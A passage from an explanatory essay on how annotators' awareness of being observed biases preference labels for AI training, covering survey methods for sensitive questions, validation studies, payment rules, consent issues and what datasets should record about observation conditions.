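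Everyone labels the same pairs of replies. Half are sensitive, such as two jokes or two answers about immigration, and half are neutral, such as two soup recipes. Outsiders decide beforehand which reply in each sensitive pair looks more respectable. For the main comparison, the company subtracts the anonymous group's rate of choosing that reply from the reviewed group's rate. It then does the same for the published group. The neutral pairs show whether an audience also makes people choose more consistently, and the neutral-pair correction can adjust for this.

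A gap between the groups could still have several causes. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts a person's answer only if she has someone in mind, thinks he can work out her answer, thinks she knows which answer he prefers, and expects a bad consequence if she gives a different one. Ideally the experiment changes only whether the reviewer can link an answer to her. But a reviewer who knows her name may also be able to stop her getting work, which gives her more to lose. A fourth group, whose reviewer sees names but has no say over work or pay, would help separate embarrassment from fear of losing income.

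Anonymous annotators may also want to please the client, and de Quidt and colleagues' opposite cues could bound this effect. Some may not believe the promise of anonymity. If a fifth of the anonymous annotators think the reviewer can identify them, and choose accordingly, a true gap of 5 percentage points will be measured as 4. The company should therefore ask everyone at the end who they thought would see their labels.

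### How many annotators it takes

Suppose the anonymous group chooses the respectable reply 50% of the time and the reviewed group 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels in each group must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two choice rates. This gives 7.85 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560. If each annotator supplied one label, the three groups would need about 4,700 people.

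Collecting several labels from each person is cheaper, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other. If each annotator labels m sensitive pairs and her labels have a correlation of c, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)c times as many labels as it would with one label per person. With 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, or about 4,530 labels from 227 annotators in each group. With a correlation of 0.3, each group would need about 520 annotators.

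These figures apply to the average shift across all the sensitive pairs. If an audience shifts only one pair in ten by 5 points, the average shift is half a point, and the company would need about 100 times as many labels to detect it. Choosing pairs that really would embarrass someone therefore makes the effect easier to detect.

Even the anonymous group may not fully reveal its private preferences. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study by Kreuter and colleagues that compared alumni's answers about poor grades with their university's records. Alumni falsely denied poor grades most often when an interviewer telephoned, but false denials were still common in automated calls and online.

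### Randomised response

A promise of anonymity works only if annotators believe it. Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to protect people even when their names are on their answers.

Suppose a company asks an annotator whether she prefers a crude joke to a clean one. She privately tosses two coins. If both land heads (probability 1/4), she says yes regardless of her preference. If both land tails (probability 1/4), she says no regardless. Otherwise (probability 1/2), she answers truthfully.

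If 45% of annotators say yes, the coins account for 25 percentage points. The other 20 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so 40% of annotators prefer the crude joke:

true share = (0.45 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.40

Her supervisor can't be sure that a yes means she prefers the crude joke, but it raises the probability that she does from 40% to 67%.

With 1,000 answers, randomised response has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so it needs about four times as many people for the same precision. Developers who trained a reward model on these answers would have to account for the coin flips by setting the chance of a yes to 1/4 plus half the probability from the Bradley–Terry rule. Otherwise, they would estimate a difference in reward of −0.2 between the jokes instead of −0.4.

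The method becomes inaccurate when people don't answer as the coins require. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) explains that many versions of randomised response leave some bias because people are reluctant to give false answers that incriminate them. If one in five of the annotators whose coins require a yes says no instead, the share of yeses falls from 45% to 40%, and the estimate falls from 40% to 30%.

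### List experiments

A list experiment hides a person's answer in a total. To adapt it to preference labels, a company could show annotators four neutral pairs of replies and ask only for the number of pairs in which they prefer the first reply. A random half of the annotators would also see a fifth pair, in which the first reply is a crude joke. If the average count is 2.1 without the fifth pair and 2.5 with it, about 40% of annotators prefer the crude joke.

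The calculation assumes that annotators don't lie about the jokes when they report their totals, and that adding the jokes doesn't change their answers about the other pairs. The list also fails to hide some annotators' answers. An annotator with five pairs who reports a total of five has revealed that she prefers the crude joke. Annotators also still know their own answers, so, as Blair and colleagues point out, a list can't remove a bias that comes from self-image.

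List experiments need very large samples. In Blair and colleagues' main example, a direct question put to 2,000 people is biased by 10 percentage points and has a standard error of 1.1 points. A list experiment of the same size has a standard error of 4.1 points and would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. With 1,000 people, a direct question will usually come closer to the truth than a list experiment unless its bias is more than about 5.5 points.

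Researchers can cut the variance of a list experiment by about half if everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive item in only one of them. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes another approach, which combines the list with a direct question. People who openly admit to something embarrassing are probably telling the truth, so the list is needed only for the others. A list experiment still estimates only a rate for a group, so a developer could use it to check how far off the ordinary labels are but would struggle to train a model on it.

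Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same topics and found that the bias was typically less than 10 percentage points. They found almost none in measures of prejudice, but people overstated their support for authoritarian governments. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* combined 246 estimates and found that people reported the sensitive item 8.9 percentage points more often in a list than when asked directly. These comparisons can't establish which answer was true.

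### Checks against a real vote and a die

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 58% voted against it. Many opponents evidently didn't want to admit their view. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong, and compared their answers with the official results.

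Direct questions underestimated the vote against the amendment by an average of 24 percentage points per county, and the list experiment underestimated it by 15. Randomised response overestimated it by only 4. The list experiment also failed a statistical test of its assumptions, because the answers implied a negative number of people in one group.

Randomised response did well even though its design did little to hide how opponents voted. The coin could force a yes but never a no, so anyone who followed the rules and said no revealed a vote against the amendment. Some people also seem to have ignored the coin. When the interviewers asked about a practice toss, 65% of those who answered said it had landed heads. Under one assumption about what these people did, the estimated vote against the amendment was 55%, 10 points too low but still closer to the actual result than the estimate from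 direct questions.

Höglinger and Jann checked individual answers and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave 6,152 workers on Mechanical Turk a chance to win $2 with an on-screen die. Some workers privately predicted the roll and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could tell which of these workers lied, but comparing their reports with the odds of a correct guess showed that about 25% did. The other workers won if they rolled a six, which the computer could check, and only about 5% of them cheated. The researchers then asked everyone, directly or indirectly, whether they had been honest.

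In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters confessed when asked directly, and randomised response with forced answers did no better. A newer version, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in January or February. Respondents say only whether their two answers are the same. This method identified about 28% of the cheaters but also counted 11% of the honest people as cheaters.

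The crosswise model put the overall rate of cheating at about 15%, closer to the true 25% than any other method. But more than half of that 15% came from honest people wrongly counted as cheaters. Confusion might explain this, since people who answer at random say "the same" half of the time, and the formula counts half of them as cheaters. If a fifth of honest people answered at random, the method would count 10% of all honest people as cheaters.

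These false positives cast doubt on studies that treat a higher estimate as a better one. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found that the method's estimates averaged 4.88 points higher than those from direct questions across 141 items. False positives at the rate found in the dice games could produce a gap that large even if no additional respondents admitted the truth.

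In the game where the computer could check, about 70% of cheaters confessed when asked directly. Fewer seemed to confess under the indirect methods, although the differences were not clearly significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that when a method makes it safe to confess, people can also lie safely.

The studies differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. The Mississippi interviewers spoke to people by telephone and gave them a practice question, while the Mechanical Turk workers were alone at a screen and may have felt anonymous already. The Mississippi study also checked only county totals, in which opposite errors can cancel out. For most preference labels, an AI company can use a simpler method than coins or lists. It controls who reads the labels, so it can remove the reviewer instead of disguising the answer. The coin and list methods are more useful when annotators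 have good reason not to trust the company.

### Real consequences and repeated pairs

An annotator loses nothing by pretending to have a preference if she never has to live with the result. A company could give her a reason to choose what she wants by letting her pick which of two chatbots she will use for the rest of the week, or which of two stories she will finish reading. This is a good test of her own taste, but not of what she thinks other people should get, and it takes much longer than clicking on a reply.

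But even with real stakes, people behave differently when they can be observed. The prize in both dice games was $2, yet about five times as many people cheated when nobody could check. Similarly, if the company can see which chatbot an annotator uses, she may put up with a dull one for a week to look serious.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing people the same pair twice to find answers that don't reflect an opinion. This can also measure the effect of an audience if the audience changes between the two showings. Some annotators might label a pair anonymously in March and under review in April, while others do the reverse. The company needs fewer people this way than with two separate groups, because it compares each person with herself. Suppose a fifth of annotators change their answer, with 12.5% of all annotators moving towards the respectable reply and 7.5% away from it. To detect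 this 5-point shift on one pair, the company would need about 630 people, compared with about 3,100 split between two groups.

The design fails if people remember their earlier answer and stick to it. Someone who notices both the repeated pair and the new reviewer may also guess the purpose and act accordingly. Leaving a long gap and showing many other pairs between the two rounds would help, but some annotators will leave before the second round.

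### Neutral wording and a hidden purpose

A collector can easily remove many hints about which labels it wants. It can hide which model is the client's, randomise which reply appears first, and ask "Which reply would you rather receive?" instead of "Which reply is more appropriate?" These steps reduce demand effects, but they don't help when an annotator knows that her supervisor will read her labels. Rewording the question may also change its meaning, since an annotator might want to receive a crude joke and still think it inappropriate.

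The order of questions matters too. In pretests for the Mississippi survey, people were more likely to refuse to answer indirect questions about politics if they had already heard the direct one. A company that wants to ask annotators about embarrassment or who they think is watching should therefore wait until they have finished labelling.

An endorsement experiment hides its purpose better. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked people for their opinion of the state's governor, after telling a random half that he had campaigned for the amendment. If that half liked him less than the other half did, this suggested opposition to the amendment. The method overestimated opposition by about 7 percentage points, and its standard errors were about twice those of randomised response.

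A company could similarly ask annotators to rate a chatbot's summary of a news story and tell half of them that the chatbot also tells crude jokes. But the difference in ratings between the two groups doesn't directly show how many people dislike the jokes, so the company needs a statistical model to estimate that number. Annotators who enjoy the jokes might also lower their ratings because they know a reviewer will see them. And if annotators later discover the real purpose of the task, they may start looking for a hidden purpose in all their other tasks.

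### Paying for surprising answers

Paying annotators to agree with one another gives those with unusual tastes a reason to hide them. Bayesian truth serum is a payment rule that tries to avoid this. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her score for answer k is

ln(x_k/y_k) + α × (score for her prediction)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when the respondent's prediction matches the actual shares, and α sets the weight of that score.

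Suppose 30% of annotators choose the crude joke, but everyone predicted 20%. Those who chose it score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who chose the clean joke score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose them. People tend to give higher estimates of how common their own taste is than others do, so an annotator who likes the crude joke should expect it to be more popular than others predict, which gives her a reason to say she likes it.

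The incentive is weaker if an annotator expects others to hide their taste. Suppose 62% privately prefer the crude joke but only 33% say so. If everyone correctly predicts 33%, both answers score zero, and the rule gives nobody a reason to be honest. The bonus also has to outweigh the embarrassment, and few annotators will work through the logarithms to see why honest answers earn a larger bonus. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the rule to language models instead, rewarding a model for reporting its answer truthfully. This avoids having to explain the rule to people but doesn't show how well it would work on annotators.

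### Recording people without reminding them

An unobtrusive log, like the one kept by the soap dispensers in the German intensive care unit, records behaviour without drawing attention to itself. A chatbot company can keep one by noting whether users copy a reply, ask again or leave. Such logs are cheap and cover ordinary behaviour, but they rarely show why someone acted. A user might leave because the reply was useless or because it answered her question.

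People may also suspect that their actions are being logged even if nobody has told them so. Höglinger and Jann didn't tell participants that they were recording the die rolls, but participants could easily guess that this was possible. That probably explains much of the difference between the 25% and 5% cheating rates.

The more serious objection is that people should know about the recording and agree to it, but telling them may bring back the effect the log was meant to avoid. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments on consent, only the people who read about the training behaved differently, so the most natural data may come from people who gave the least informed consent.

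Asking for permission afterwards would respect people's wishes but could distort the sample. Suppose 40 of 100 users chose the crude joke, and 20 of those 40 ask the company to delete their data while everyone else gives permission. The crude joke's share falls from 40% to 25%. The company would also have recorded people before they agreed, and those who object may not consider deletion enough.

A better compromise is to ask people in advance for permission to record a few sessions without telling them which ones. If an annotator's concern about her image is proportional to the chance that someone will see her choice, recording one session in 20 would shrink an image term from −1.2 to −0.06. But she may worry about rare exposure more than that, especially if one embarrassing recording could get her fired.

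A company can also count how many people choose each reply without storing who they were. People can then consent without exposing themselves, provided they trust the company to keep its promise. But the company could no longer find careless annotators or compare the same person's answers over time.

### Algorithms that allow for an audience

If a company records the observation condition of every label, it can include the observer in its choice model. It would treat each label as a draw from what the population chooses under that condition, rather than as a random draw from the whole population's preferences, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual assumption. It could then estimate the private value and the image term separately and train its model on the private value alone.

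The private labels must cover similar topics, because the image term for crude jokes poorly predicts the one for advice on avoiding tax. If annotators thought someone was watching when they gave the private labels, the algorithm will treat their image management as a real preference.

An algorithm can account for teaching by assuming that a demonstrator chose her actions to inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when this assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot may walk on the pavement and has to learn only whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere walks on it half the time, while a person who is teaching always walks on it to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

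Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone walking on the pavement. If it assumes she is just going somewhere, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes she is teaching, it puts the probability at 100%, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. So if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement, a robot that assumes she is teaching will be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

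Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot, one that takes actions at face value, as someone who is not teaching. The pairs then rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

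1. A teacher with a robot that expects teaching
2. A teacher with a literal robot
3. A person who is just doing the task with a literal robot
4. A person who is just doing the task with a robot that expects teaching

The literal robot is the safer choice when nobody knows what the demonstrator had in mind, because its worst result is at least as good as the other robot's worst.

Data from people strengthened the case against the teaching assumption. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths that Ho and colleagues' participants took across coloured tiles. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were just doing the task, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant.

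Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model better described only 70% of the participants who were supposed to be teaching. In simulations with this mix of people, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, to 90%, for the robot that expected teaching and hardly changed for the literal robot. This drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

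Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people better can make the robot's inferences worse. A restated version of their example has nine drivers at a crossing. Three don't care about pedestrians, and two of them speed through while one slows down. The other six do care, and two of them slow down while four stop.

Suppose a model has the right frequencies of each behavior for both types of driver, but starts by assuming that the types are equally common. It will rate a driver who slows down as equally likely to be either type. A worse model, which makes the same assumption and also overestimates how often caring drivers slow down rather than stop, will put the chance that he cares at 67%. That is correct, since two of the three drivers who slowed down do care, but the worse model produces this figure only because its error offsets the wrong starting assumption. With the right starting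 assumption, the better model would also give 67%.

Developers can ask demonstrators whether they were teaching, or give them all the same instruction, so that an algorithm doesn't have to infer this. A person filming kitchen tasks could do each one once as usual and once as if for a beginner, and label each recording. This doubles the filming, and the "as usual" recordings would still show how she acts on camera, but developers could use the labels to choose the algorithm's assumption about whether she was teaching.

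### What a dataset should record

Data collectors should publish each dataset with a description of who its annotators thought was watching, because later users can't ask them. Blair and colleagues' four conditions are a good starting point. The table adds details that affect who stays in the dataset and what a label means.

| What to record | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Who could see each label, and whether it carried a name | "One reviewer at the vendor saw labels with worker IDs. The client saw them without IDs." |
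| Who annotators thought could see it | "In an exit survey, 70% named a reviewer, 20% named the client and 10% thought nobody would look." |
| What annotators knew about the preferred answers | "Full guidelines attached. Annotators saw the correct answer after each test question." |
| What an unwelcome answer could cost | "Workers lost access to tasks if they failed more than 20% of test questions." |
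| What annotators knew about training | "The consent form mentioned AI training. We did not check who read it." |
| Monitoring | "One screenshot every ten minutes from 3 August." |
| Selection and filtering | "We removed 12% of annotators for low agreement. Their labels are in a separate file." |
| Instructions to demonstrators | "We asked people to work as usual and not to narrate." |

Collectors should ask annotators what they believed about the study, because the official arrangements are a poor guide to their beliefs. Blair and colleagues found that participants in the Afrobarometer, a large survey of African countries, varied widely in who they thought was behind it. A short exit survey costs little, though annotators may be reluctant to tell the company collecting the data that they doubted its promises.

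The choice of labelers can affect labels as much as supervision does. Coyne reports that OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants for its InstructGPT work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The researchers also scored applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts. Anyone using those labels to study public opinion would need to know how the labelers were screened.

Observation conditions often change during a project, so they should be recorded for each label and not just for the dataset as a whole. With a date and a condition code on each label, others can compare labels from before and after a change. If nobody knows the conditions, as with many older datasets, the entry should be marked "unknown", because readers could easily take a blank to mean "private".
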